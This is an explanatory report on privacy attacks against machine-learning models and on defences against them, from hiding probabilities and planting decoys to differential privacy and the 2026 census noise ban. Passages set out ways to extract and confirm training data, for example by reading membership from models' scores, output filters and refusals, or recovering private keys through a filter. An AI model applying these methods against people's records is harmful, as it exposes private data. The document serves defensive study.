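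To judge which means are reasonably likely to be used, regulators may look at the training data and the model, how the developer released it, the additional information that would allow identification, the cost and time needed to get that information, and the available technology. A public model that strangers can attack in unknown ways may need more testing than one that only a company's employees can use.

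This list makes the time and money needed for confirmation relevant. A developer who argued in 2020 that an investigator would need hours to tie a forum account to a name could not rely on that argument now that an agent does it for a few dollars. The list leaves out the attacker's potential gain, although under the decision rule a large gain can justify an expensive check. The Board also doesn't give a number for "insignificant". A one in 100 chance that an address is real was five times what the emailer needed, even though it sounds small.

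In other respects the Board's test is stricter than the views that rely on an attacker's doubt. It protects each person, so a low average error rate or a low average success rate would not be enough. The Board also does not require that the attacker know which outputs are correct. It says that extracted personal data may be accurate or inaccurate, so the test could cover cases like Holmen's.

The rules were still unsettled in late 2026, with the EDPB taking comments until 30 October on its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). According to *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026), the draft allows the same data to be anonymous for one organization and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. Reconstructed records without names might then be anonymous for a small research group but personal for a data broker that has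 names and addresses to match them with.

On 21 October, EU governments agreed their position on a package of changes to data law. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that it would open personal data to AI training, and noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the result "massive loopholes for AI". The position is not yet law, and permission to train on personal data would not determine whether the finished model still contains any.

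## Defences that hide confidence, plant decoys or block outside checks

An attacker who follows the steps in the earlier sections ranks candidates by the model's confidence, then checks the top ones against outside sources. A defender can make this ranking unreliable by hiding the confidence or mixing in false candidates that score as well as the real ones, and can also make the outside checks fail.

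### Hiding the model's confidence

The best-known attempt to hide confidence protects classifiers, models that sort records into categories and return a score for each category. Attackers had learned to train a second classifier that reads those scores and decides whether a record was in the training data. Small, carefully chosen changes to a classifier's input can make it give wrong answers, so *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) adds noise to the scores that pushes the attacker's classifier towards random guessing. The noise never changes which category scores highest. Defenders don't know which classifier the attacker uses, so they train their own, choose noise that fools it, and rely on the same noise to fool the attacker's.

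MemGuard adds this noise only some of the time, so an attacker could have sent the same record repeatedly and compared the noisy scores with the true ones. Jia and colleagues prevented this by tying the random choice to the record, so the same record always gets the same scores.

Tests of the defence used location histories, Texas hospital records and images of colorectal tissue. Without it, the attacks correctly classified 58% to 81% of records as members or non-members, on an equal mix of the two. On the locations and the tissue images, enough noise reduced every attack's accuracy to 50%.

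Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, then ignored the scores and looked only at the category the model chose. The crudest version of their approach accepts a record as a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. On an equal mix, its accuracy is

1/2 + (accuracy on training records − accuracy on other records) / 2

MemGuard doesn't change which category the model chooses, so it can't affect the accuracy of a crude test that guesses a record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. Jia and colleagues' hospital model correctly classified nearly 100% of its training records and 51.6% of others, which gives this test an accuracy of 74.2%. The best of their own attacks reached 74.0% on the same model before MemGuard added any noise.

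A sharper version alters the record slightly, many times over, and watches how often the model's answer changes. Models tend to be steadier on records from their training data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared this test with a score-based attack, with and without MemGuard:

| Records | Score-based attack, no defence | Score-based attack, with MemGuard | Category-only attack, with or without MemGuard |
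|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Locations | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Census income | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

These are average accuracies on models that had badly overfit, so they are weak evidence of whether an attacker could name any one member with near-certainty. But the last column shows that the model leaked as much with MemGuard as without it. The original tests missed this because their attackers had tuned their classifiers on undefended models. Even the noisy scores may reveal members. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, cites work by Song and Mittal in which attacks using simple measurements of the scores still worked against MemGuard.

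An attacker can estimate a language model's probabilities even when they are withheld, by repeating a request and counting how often each output appears. If the model gives a phone number a probability of 0.35, a handful of attempts will usually reveal it. If the probability is one in 1,000, an attacker who can read probabilities learns this from a single request, while one who can't needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the number even once. Hiding probabilities therefore protects weakly memorized text more than text the model often reproduces.

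The attacker does lose a useful filter. In the benchmark described earlier, a strict cut-off on the model's scores raised precision from 51% to 89%. Part of that filter can be rebuilt from text alone, though. Hallinan and colleagues found that their text-only membership test matched or beat several tests that read probabilities, and that it tended to improve as they collected more continuations. (Some of their benchmarks sorted texts by date, which flatters every test.)

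### What providers return in 2026

The largest providers have cut back on access to a model's probabilities, which developers usually get as logarithms. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for its programming interface, still lists an option to return them for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but support varies by model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for probabilities unless the model answers without reasoning first. GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can answer that way, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't, so they return no probabilities.

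Anthropic offers an interface that lets developers use OpenAI's software with its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores requests for probabilities, and the matching field in the reply is "always empty".

In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* introduced probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform as a way for developers to see how sure the model was. About a year later, the developer J_Kvt found them missing from newer models and asked on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a bug. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return probabilities and that this is intended.

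Neither the reply nor OpenAI's guide gives privacy as the reason for the change, but an attacker sorting output from these models now has to work from text. The change doesn't protect downloadable models such as Kimi K3, because whoever runs the model can compute every probability.

### Making wrong guesses look right

Decoys have a longer history in password security. Websites usually store passwords as hashes, scrambled forms that cannot be directly unscrambled. A thief who steals the hashes can scramble a guessed password the same way and look for a match, which confirms the guess without any contact with the website.

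*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposed storing several false passwords beside each real one. A thief who steals the password file and recovers them all can't tell which one the user chose. A separate computer, the honeychecker, can tell them apart and raises an alarm when somebody logs in with a decoy. It has to be separate because a thief who can steal the password file can probably read everything else on the same machine.

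eWeek's *Polluting Password Files Can Make Attacks Detectable* reports that 20 decoys per password would give a better than 95% chance of detecting an attack. The figure follows from counting. If all 21 passwords look equally plausible, the thief picks a decoy 20 times in 21, or 95.2% of the time. Under the decision rule from the last section, a login is then worth trying only if the gain from a real password is more than 20 times the loss from an alarm. A thief who could take $1,000 from an account should leave it alone if an alarm would cost more than $50.

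This assumes that the 21 passwords look equally plausible. A random string next to "fluffy2009" is easy to spot as a decoy. Password reuse is a worse problem. If someone has the same password on two websites that generate decoys independently, a thief with both files can look for the one password that appears in both lists, which is almost certainly the real one.

Honey encryption applies the idea of decoys to encrypted messages. With ordinary encryption, a wrong key produces gibberish, so an attacker who can try every key will recognize the right one. In *Honey Encryption* (2014), Juels and Ristenpart designed a scheme in which wrong keys produce plausible but bogus messages.

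Suppose a phone stores a credit card number under a four-digit code, and every wrong code also produces a well-formed card number. An attacker who tries all 10,000 codes gets 10,000 possible numbers and learns almost nothing. But if the attacker finds a receipt showing the card's last four digits, only about one wrong number is likely to match along with the real one, so nearly all of the protection is gone.

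The scheme also requires a model, built in advance, of what plausible messages look like. Building one is manageable for card numbers but much harder for ordinary prose, which Juels and Ristenpart left as an open question. Beunardeau, Ferradi and colleagues (2017), in *Honey Encryption for Language*, describe as "mild" a later attempt that relied on simple models of passwords.

Language models already produce decoys by accident. GPT-Neo-1.3B printed invented email addresses among real Enron ones, which helped hide the real addresses roughly as honeywords, or decoy passwords, hide a real password. But nobody designed the invented addresses to be convincing, and attackers can often use the model's probabilities to tell memorized strings from invented ones.

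### False personal data in the training set

A developer could plant better decoys by putting them in the training data, so that the model memorizes false details as firmly as true ones. *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence* (Oualha, 2025) surveys two similar techniques. In one, developers replace names, numbers and other identifying details with synthetic values before training. The other is a form of unlearning, the attempt to remove information from a trained model. Developers train the model a little further on copies of the sensitive record with randomly chosen wrong labels.

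Oualha's survey reports no test of whether an attacker can tell the false details from the real ones, and such tests seem scarce. The argument for training-data decoys therefore depends mainly on two conditions.

Decoys work only if the model is as confident in them as in the real data, and confidence depends heavily on repetition, as it did with the Enron addresses. A decoy planted once would do little to hide an address that appears 50 times.

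Replacing a repeated detail with a different false value each time can expose the real one. Suppose a woman's phone number appears in 50 emails and the software meant to find phone numbers misses five of them. If the software writes a new random number into each of the other 45, her real number will stand out because it is the only one that appears more than once. If it writes the same false number into all 45, the false number will appear nine times as often as hers. But using the same number also keeps her emails linked, so someone who identifies her from one of them has identified her in the rest.

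Decoys also work only if no second source can separate them from real data. In an earlier example, finding a name and number together in a search multiplied the odds that the pair was real by 800. If a developer plants nine decoys for every real number, an attacker who has only the model's output is right one time in ten. After a search match, the attacker is right about 99% of the time. To keep the odds even after a match, the developer would need 800 decoys for each real number.

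Decoys should be more effective for facts that nobody can look up, such as diagnoses, but these are also the facts where a false statement does the most damage. If a developer plants a record saying that an invented Ruth Calloway has epilepsy, and a real person has that name, her employer may get that false diagnosis from the model. Her position would be much like that of Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, except that the developer would have written the falsehood on purpose. The GDPR's duty to keep personal data accurate could apply in her case, as it may in his. Oualha adds that many jurisdictions can treat even pseudonyms as personal data.

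False phone numbers can cause a milder form of the same harm, because a random number may ring a stranger's phone, as happened to Fernando. Decoys that are safe for bystanders are usually easy to recognize. For example, North American phone companies set aside 555-0100 to 555-0199 for fiction, so decoys from that range would bother nobody, but an attacker could immediately discard them.

Decoys also don't stop an attacker who can tolerate many wrong addresses. The mass emailer in the last section made money as long as at least 0.2% of addresses were real. With 100 real addresses among 10,000, a defender would have to add 40,000 decoys to lower the share to 0.2%. Some of the decoys would belong to real people, who would then get the fraudulent message.

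### Making the outside check fail

Cancelling a leaked access key is the most effective defence in this section. Once the service refuses the key, the attacker can't use it, however certain they are that it was real. But owners often leave leaked keys working for years. Services could rely less on owners by issuing keys that expire. If every key lasted 90 days, a model released a year after its developer collected the training data would have memorized only expired keys.

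The usual advice for account lookups is to give the same reply whether or not the account exists. Suppose a clinic's password-reset page replies "we have no patient with that address" for some email addresses and "we have sent you a link" for others. Anyone with Ruth Calloway's address can then find out whether she is a patient. If the page always replies "if this address has an account, we have sent a link", and takes the same time in both cases, it no longer reveals this. The defence fails if any other part of the site still answers differently, as sign-up forms often do because they have to refuse an address that is already registered.

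Access keys can't be protected from outside checks. A service has to accept valid keys and reject invalid ones, so anyone who has a key can always find out whether it works by trying it.

A service can make it risky to test leaked keys by letting its customers scatter decoys, which open nothing and alert their owner when somebody tries them. In the last section, an attacker lost almost nothing by automatically checking a dead key, but with decoys any check could set off an alarm. If one key in 20 on an attacker's list is a decoy, the attacker has less than a 1% chance of testing 100 keys without setting one off. An attacker who hides behind somebody else's computer may not care, but the alarm still warns the owner that a leak has happened and that the real keys next to the decoy need cancelling. Some checks never reach the service. GitGuardian and Google matched leaked private keys to websites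 through public logs, and a decoy can't detect that unless its owner also watches for it elsewhere.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that limiting each user's requests, a possible defence against repeated sampling, would work against their membership attack, because an attacker can open more accounts. Even with fewer than 100 queries per record, their attacks were about four percentage points more accurate than a crude test that checks only whether the model got the record right.

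A service could respond by comparing requests across all its users. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) examines a filter that does this to protect image classifiers from attackers who submit many near-identical pictures. The filter rejects any picture too similar to one that anybody has submitted before. The researchers simulated users submitting 1,000 pictures, then submitted the same pictures and 1,000 others. The filter rejected all of the first set and none of the second. Anyone with a copy of a private photograph could therefore find out whether somebody else has sent it to the service. The researchers suggest that the filter could wait for a random number of similar pictures before rejecting one, but they did not test this.

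### Filters that confirm what they block

Filters that protect training data can also reveal what it contains. GitHub's Copilot, for example, has a filter that blocks suggestions matching its training code. If such a filter compares text exactly, any passage it stops the model from printing was certainly in the training data, and any passage it lets through was certainly not. This is more reliable than any test based on probabilities, because the filter checks the training data itself.

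Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on Copilot with code that programmers had added to one popular project over several years. With the filter on, Copilot could produce every piece of code added after October 2021. The filter often blocked code added before that date, with some exceptions, probably because it matches text only approximately. They concluded that GitHub had last collected its training data in October 2021, which was also the cut-off for other OpenAI models of the time.

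Researchers simulated an attack on private keys, the long random strings that protect connections to servers. They gave GPT-Neo models a filter that blocked exact matches to listed text, and put 1,000 keys on the list without training the models on them. From the filter's behaviour alone, they recovered about 90% of the keys, using an average of roughly 340,000 requests per key. They recovered as many keys with the smallest model, which had 125 million parameters, as with one that had 2.7 billion. The models had memorized nothing about the keys, so the leak came entirely from the filter. Training with a proven limit on what the model learns, as in differential privacy, would not have prevented it.

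Query limits are more useful here than against membership tests, because a service that would never notice 30 requests for the same phone number might well notice 340,000 for the same key.

Other parts of a system can leak in similar ways. Removing duplicates before training makes memorization less likely, but it also means that one person's record can decide whether someone else's near-copy stays in the data. An attacker who could add records to an image classifier's training set used this to identify 98% of members at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. LiRA, which ignores the duplicates, identified 2.7% at the same rate. Debenedetti and colleagues still advise developers to remove duplicates, since leaving them in exposes far more people. They also point to tools that detect AI-written text by searching a log of everything a model has produced. With such a tool, anyone who holds a private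 letter could check whether a user had got it from the model.

### Refusals and removed records

Debenedetti and colleagues did not test refusals, but the same reasoning applies to them. A refusal is evidence only if the system refuses real candidates more often than invented ones, and its strength is the ratio of the two rates. Suppose a chatbot declines to repeat 95% of the phone numbers in its training data and 1% of those that are not. A refusal then multiplies the odds that a number was in the data by 95, so a candidate that started at 1% becomes about 49% likely. If the chatbot declines 95% of all private phone numbers, real or invented, the ratio is one and a refusal gives the attacker no evidence.

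A developer should make refusals depend on the type of content requested, not on whether the answer is in the training data. If a filter blocks everything in the form of a private key, a refusal doesn't show whether any particular key was in the training data. The filter will also block the harmless example keys that programmers put in documentation, which developers may find hard to accept.

Refusing to discuss one named person is the worst case. If OpenAI had responded to Holmen's complaint by making ChatGPT refuse to discuss him but no one else in Trondheim, anyone who typed his name would have learned that there was something to hide.

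Removing a person's record can expose the person too. Suppose a clinic trains a model on its patients' records, and Ruth Calloway has hers removed before the next version. Somebody who can compare the two versions may see that the new one has become less confident about her than about anyone else, which suggests that she was a patient and asked for her record to be removed. Unlearning with wrong labels could leave evidence even in the new version alone, if it makes the model less likely to state her true diagnosis than a model never trained on her record.

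Developers can avoid that mark by retraining without the record. In SISA, a method Oualha describes, they divide the training data into parts, train a separate small model on each, and combine the answers. To remove a record, they retrain only the model trained on it. An attacker could still compare the versions from before and after the removal, but removing many records at once, along with routine updates, would make it harder to tell whose record had gone.

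### Which question each defence obscures

The defences differ sharply in which of the three questions about a candidate they hide.

| Defence | Was it in the training data? | Is it true? | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding or blurring probabilities | Harder to tell | Harder only if the attacker relied on the model's scores | No effect |
| False details in the training data | No effect, since the decoys were in it too | Hidden until a second source separates them | Hidden until someone tries the detail |
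| Honeywords | Does not apply | Hidden, and a wrong guess raises an alarm | Hidden in the same way |
| Cancelling or expiring keys | No effect | No effect | The answer becomes no |
| Uniform replies to account lookups | No effect | Hidden on that site | Hidden on that site |
| Decoy keys with an alarm | No effect | No effect | Riskier to find out |
| Filter that blocks exact training text | Revealed | No effect | No effect |

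Cancelling keys blocks an outside check and hiding probabilities conceals the model's confidence, so a company can use both without either weakening the other. Decoys and exact filters combine badly. If a developer plants false phone numbers and then blocks everything that matches the training data, the filter will block real and false numbers alike, and an attacker will learn that both were in the data. But if the developer leaves the decoys off the filter's list, the filter will block only the real numbers, and an attacker can tell them apart from the decoys.

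Phone numbers remain the hardest details to protect. Ruth Calloway can't let hers expire every 90 days, because her friends need it, and her phone company can't make every number respond the same way when a stranger calls. Once a model prints the number beside her name, a search or a call can confirm it, and none of the defences in the table would prevent that for long.

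## Differential privacy as a limit on what can be confirmed

A defender who hides a model's probabilities or plants decoys has to guess how the attacker will work. MemGuard failed because an attacker ignored the scores it had blurred. Differential privacy limits how much a model or a table can depend on any one person's record, and the limit applies to every attack on that model or table, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It can restrict how much a model helps a stranger work out Ruth Calloway's number, but it can't stop the stranger from calling her.

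### How far the odds can move

Suppose Ruth's clinic trains a model on its patients' records, and an insurer wants to know whether hers was among them. Let D be the records with hers included and D′ the same records without it. The training adds random noise, so the same records can lead to many different models. M(D) stands for whichever one comes out. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, give the standard definition. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

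Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) controls how far the two probabilities may differ, and a smaller value means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure.

When δ is zero, Bayes' rule turns the definition into a limit on what the insurer can learn. Whichever model o the insurer sees,

odds after = odds before × Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ≤ odds before × e^ε

The prior odds include everything else the insurer knows. The ratio stays within e^ε whoever the other patients are, so the bound holds even if the insurer has all of their records. It also holds however the insurer studies the model, because reading its probabilities, sampling it a million times and inspecting its parameters all start from the same o.

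| ε | Largest factor on the odds | Starting from 1%, at most | Starting from 50%, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

The same factor limits a membership test, whose true positive rate can't exceed e^ε times its false positive rate. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1%, the attacker needed a ratio of 891 between these rates to reach 90% precision. The natural logarithm of 891 is about 6.8, so no test can reach 90% precision in that example if the model's ε is lower than that. An ε of 2 would rule out even the test in that example with a ratio of 8.2.

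The definition also holds with D and D′ exchanged, so the model gives equally limited evidence that Ruth was absent. If the clinic later removes her record and trains a second model, the sum of the two models' epsilons limits what an attacker can learn about her by comparing them.

δ needs to be tiny, because a program that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε at zero. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, it would expose one person on average. Developers therefore choose a δ well below one divided by the number of records. A δ that small affects only tests so strict that they accept almost no members.

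### Guessing the secret itself

A fraudster wants Ruth's phone number, and cares little whether her record was in the data. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, proved a matching bound for this case. Let κ be the chance that the attacker's best guess is right before seeing the model. With δ at zero, the chance after seeing it is at most

κ × e^ε

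If the developer had left Ruth's record out, the attacker would learn nothing new about her number from the model, and any guess would have a probability of at most κ of being right. Including the record can multiply the probability that the attacker makes any particular guess by at most e^ε.

Suppose the fraudster knows all of Ruth's phone number except the last four digits, so κ is one in 10,000. The fraudster can check guesses by calling, which allows more than one try. By the same argument, the chance of success in 100 tries is at most 100 × κ × e^ε. Without the model, it would be 1%.

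| ε | One guess right, at most | One of 100 checked guesses right, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 55% |
| 8 | 30% | no limit |

The bound helps less with facts that have few possible values. If an attacker thinks it equally likely that Ruth does or doesn't have diabetes, κ is one half, and the bound κ × e^ε exceeds 100% once ε exceeds 0.7. The odds are still limited, because changing her answer in the data amounts to removing one record and adding another, which can shift the odds by a factor of at most e^2ε. At an ε of 1, a 50% suspicion could rise to at most 88%.

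Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, computed tighter limits from the exact settings of a training run and built an attack that came close to reaching them. They also found that two runs with the same ε can differ considerably in how often reconstruction succeeds, so developers who publish the same ε may not offer the same protection against a fraudster.

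### Language models trained with noise

DP-SGD is the usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee. Ordinary training works through the data in small batches. For each batch, the program computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters so that it fits those records better. DP-SGD makes two changes:

1. The program computes a separate gradient for each record and shrinks any that exceeds a set length, so no record can push the model further than that.
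2. It adds random noise, scaled to that length, before it adjusts the parameters.

The noise is large enough to hide one record's influence, but a pattern shared by thousands of records shifts the model in the same direction each time, so the model can still learn it. Each step adds some privacy loss, and the developer totals this loss over the whole run to get ε.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters trained from scratch with DP-SGD (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰). Google judged it about as capable as models trained without differential privacy some five years earlier, such as GPT-2. When researchers prompted it with 50-token openings from its training text, they detected no memorization of what came next.

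The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. A sequence may be part of a long document or several short ones joined together. If Ruth's number appears in one sequence, the row for an ε of 2 applies. If it appears in k sequences, the limit on how much the odds can be multiplied becomes e^(kε). The row for 4 therefore applies with two sequences, and the row for 8 with four, where a 1% suspicion may become 97%.

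The Enron addresses that models reproduced most often each occurred at least 50 times in The Pile. For an address in 50 sequences, the limit would be e¹⁰⁰, which is too large to give any practical protection. The model might still not print the address, but the guarantee would no longer rule it out. Google warned that VaultGemma can generally provide a fact that appears in many of its training sequences.

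A clinic can apply differential privacy to each patient rather than each record, because it knows which records belong to which patient. A developer training on web pages usually can't tell which pages mention the same person.

### Checking the guarantee by attack

A differential privacy proof gives an upper limit on leakage, ε, assuming that the developer wrote the training program correctly. An audit attacks the finished model to find a lower limit. If a membership test classifies a share t of members and a share f of non-members as members, ε must be at least ln(t/f), leaving aside δ and sampling error. If the audit finds a lower limit above the promised ε, the program contains a mistake.

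Auditors usually plant strings in the training data, as Carlini and colleagues did with their nine-digit number, and hold back similar strings for comparison. Developers had been planting random tokens, which Panda and colleagues suspected were poor test cases because a model memorizes some odd strings better than others. They instead took ordinary passages and ended each with a single token that was especially unlikely there, such as one that was rare in the fine-tuning data. A thousand of these added tokens made up about 0.003% of a dataset of 36 million tokens.

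They first tried the strings on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, fine-tuned without privacy protection. At a false positive rate of 1%, a simple test based on the model's loss found 49.6% of their planted strings, against 4.2% of the older kind. By the formula above, these rates suggest leakage equivalent to an ε of about 3.9 for the new strings and 1.4 for the older ones. When a developer reports that a model barely remembers its planted strings, the choice of strings may therefore be the reason.

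An audit of a model trained to a theoretical ε of 4 measured an ε of about 1. At an ε of 4, an attacker's 1% suspicion could rise to 36%, but at an ε of 1 it could rise only to 2.7%. Part of the gap may be a real safety margin, because the proof covers an attacker who watches every training step, while the auditors saw only the finished model's loss. The rest may be due to a weak attack, and the audit alone can't show how much each contributes. Such a result therefore does not justify advertising a clinic's model as having an ε of 1.

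### What the bound allows

Differential privacy does not protect information an attacker could infer without the person's record, such as the raised cancer risk of someone known to smoke. Similarly, a privately trained model could complete an Enron email address from the pattern first.last.

An organization can also choose an ε so large that the formal limit allows an attacker to become nearly certain. For the 2020 redistricting data, the Census Bureau chose a total ε of 19.61, of which 17.14 went to the tables about people. An ε of 17.14 allows an attacker's odds to increase by a factor of about 28 million, so the bound would permit odds of one to a million to rise to 28 to one.

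However, the bound describes the worst case. The Bureau spread that total over tables covering areas from the whole country down to single blocks, and the proof covers even an attacker who already knows every other person's answers. With an ε this large, only an experiment can show how much protection is left against a realistic attack.

### Swapping and noise under the same attack

Abowd and colleagues ran that experiment on the 2010 answers to compare the 2020 noise system with the method it replaced. They also tried two simpler forms of swapping, which moved 5% or 50% of housing units to another place in the same state. They then ran the reconstruction and linking attack described earlier on each version, using the high-quality list of names.

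The second and third columns below cover the 3.4 million vulnerable people whose race or ethnicity differed from their block's majority. The last two show how many reconstructed records match a real resident's answers, with age grouped into bands.

| Protection | Precision on vulnerable people | Vulnerable people correctly exposed | Records that agree, blocks of 1–9 people | Records that agree, blocks of 1,000 or more |
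|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 swapping | 95.2% | 2.30 million | 74.0% | 91.7% |
| 5% of homes swapped | 97.4% | 3.11 million | 94.9% | 90.6% |
| 50% of homes swapped | 77.9% | 1.57 million | 53.0% | 76.4% |
| 2020 noise system | 21.8% | 0.15 million | 8.0% | 76.0% |

The 5% version did worse than the real 2010 method because, unlike the experiment, the Bureau had targeted its swaps at small blocks and unusual households. Even with half of all households moved to the wrong location, the attacker was right about three in four vulnerable people. Swapping changes a household's recorded location but keeps its members' details together, so every household that isn't moved remains fully exposed.

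Noise changes the details in the records. The attack could link a record to only 671,000 of the vulnerable people, and it got their race and ethnicity right about as often as random guesses weighted by the block's racial and ethnic mix (20.2%). In the largest blocks, heavy swapping and noise damaged the records about equally, but heavy swapping exposed more than ten times as many vulnerable people.

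The noise also removes the attacker's best means of confirmation. A solver may still prove that only one set of records fits a block's tables, but those tables now come from a noisy file in which 92% of the records for the smallest blocks match no resident.

The experiment tested one attack, which the researchers had designed for tables without noise. An attacker who modelled the noise might do better. The researchers also tried linking names directly to the noisy file, which avoids reconstruction errors, but the precision was the same.

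### The case against the noise

The 8% figure is also what critics object to. A planner who wants to know who lives on one rural block gets mostly invented people. The loss of accuracy is smaller for larger areas, because errors in neighbouring blocks partly cancel, but some users need data for small areas, and mapmakers build voting districts from blocks.

Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) studied a test version of the noisy data and found that it undercounted people in racially and politically mixed precincts. They also argued that mapmakers could no longer be sure of giving districts equal populations, as the courts require. The Bureau then raised ε for the final release, which made the data more accurate and the formal guarantee weaker. Abowd and colleagues cite later studies that found the noisy data about as usable for redistricting as swapped data, and adequate for enforcing the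 Voting Rights Act. According to Wang, Alabama sued to block the method, the case ended without a ruling against it, and states across the country drew their maps from the noisy data. (The Bureau added no noise to the state totals that decide how many seats each state gets in Congress.)

The Census Bureau planned to use differential privacy again in 2030, according to Dwork and her co-signers. The Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* lists the ten candidate methods for protecting block populations that its working group started from, including withholding figures, rounding, three kinds of swapping, and noise.

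### The order of June 2026

The Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Census Bureau, ruled out that plan on June 4, 2026. The order is only a few pages long. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) sets out three categories of protection for the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis:

- Coarsening, which means publishing less detail through rounding, grouping or ranges, is the preferred method for every product.
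- Suppression, or withholding figures, is a last resort for cases where the law rules out coarsening or where coarsening would ruin the statistic.
- Noise infusion, which means adding random values to a dataset, "shall not be used for any statistical product".

The order doesn't override confidentiality laws, so the agencies must still keep individual answers secret with the two remaining methods. The order names no specific technique, but in August the Census Bureau published *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), which counts swapping and synthetic data as noise. The order therefore ended the 2010 method along with the 2020 one.

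The department says it aims to put accurate and objective information first. Its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told Wang that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's products, but gave no examples when Wang asked. Bureau officials added at a statistics conference on August 2 that noise is hard to explain to data users. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* another argument from that session, that users can see where an agency has rounded or withheld a figure and allow for it. That is true, although differential privacy also lets an agency publish exactly how much noise it added.

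Dwork and her co-signers object that the order returns confidentiality protection to the methods of the early 1970s. Those methods work for national totals but fail for detailed local figures, and agencies adopted noise because the public wanted that detail. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators, for example, have relied on noise since 2002 to report hiring and earnings by industry, place, and workers' age, sex, race and education. According to Economic Innovation Group's *a new threat to economic data*, noise makes such detailed tables possible.

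They also argue that coarse figures can still give people away, as the totals for the two breweries and two bottling companies did. Rounding has the same weakness. Suppose a block has 14 White residents and one who is not White, and the agency rounds every count to the nearest ten:

| | True count | Published | What the attacker can deduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14 | 10 | 5 to 14 |
| Not White | 1 | 0 | 0 to 4 |
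| Everyone | 15 | 20 | 15 to 24 |

The total is at least 15 and at most 14 of those people are White, so an attacker who checks the published zero against the other two figures can tell that at least one resident is not White. If noise had been added to each count, the attacker could not have proved this, because any of the three figures might have been off by more than the rounding allows.

Such proofs would also be more dangerous without swapping. In 2010, even if an attacker found the only possible set of records for a tiny block, there was still a one in four chance that a given record described nobody there. Equally detailed tables made from unswapped answers would remove that doubt.

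Dwork and her co-signers say the department bypassed legally required steps, and they call the order political. They point to the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, which had complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to learn individuals' citizenship status from the census. Bureau officials denied any political purpose. Hart, who runs a non-profit called the Data Foundation, argues that the matter isn't only for technicians, because staff had long presented the choice of ε as technical when it was a decision about how much risk to accept. He has a point about ε, but it doesn't apply to the order's main provision, which bans a family of methods at every value of ε.

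### What the Bureau can still publish

Accounts of the August 2 meeting conflict on how much data will disappear. Hart, who was there, reports that officials said they would discontinue no statistical product. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), working from attendees' notes, reports that they confirmed whole data sets would disappear. Both could be right if a product keeps its name but loses its tables for small places. Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the session, told the audience, "There will be consequences," and both accounts agree that small areas and small groups will lose the most.

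The clearest warning concerns redistricting data. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports the officials' remark that the Bureau last published such data without noise in 1980. That file had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block figures for only some areas. Abowd told Wang that most mapmakers would probably find heavily coarsened data unusable. Jarosz and colleagues add that leaked plans for 2030 use the order as a reason to drop questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the short census form. Dropping them would prevent attackers from reconstructing those answers, but it would also eliminate the statistics based on them.

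The first visible effect was a delay. On August 4 the Bureau said it could not yet give a date for the 2025 results of the American Community Survey. A month later, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. The results came out on October 29, and Census State Data Centers (2026) passed on a description of them as the survey's first release under the new policy.

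That release was an easy test because the one-year results cover only places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a supplementary set (Census Bureau, 2026). Small towns and neighbourhoods depend on the five-year results, and on December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to publish the next set in January 2027. The Bureau protected four of that set's five years of data with the old methods. Jarosz and colleagues expect the 2029 set to be the first with no noise.

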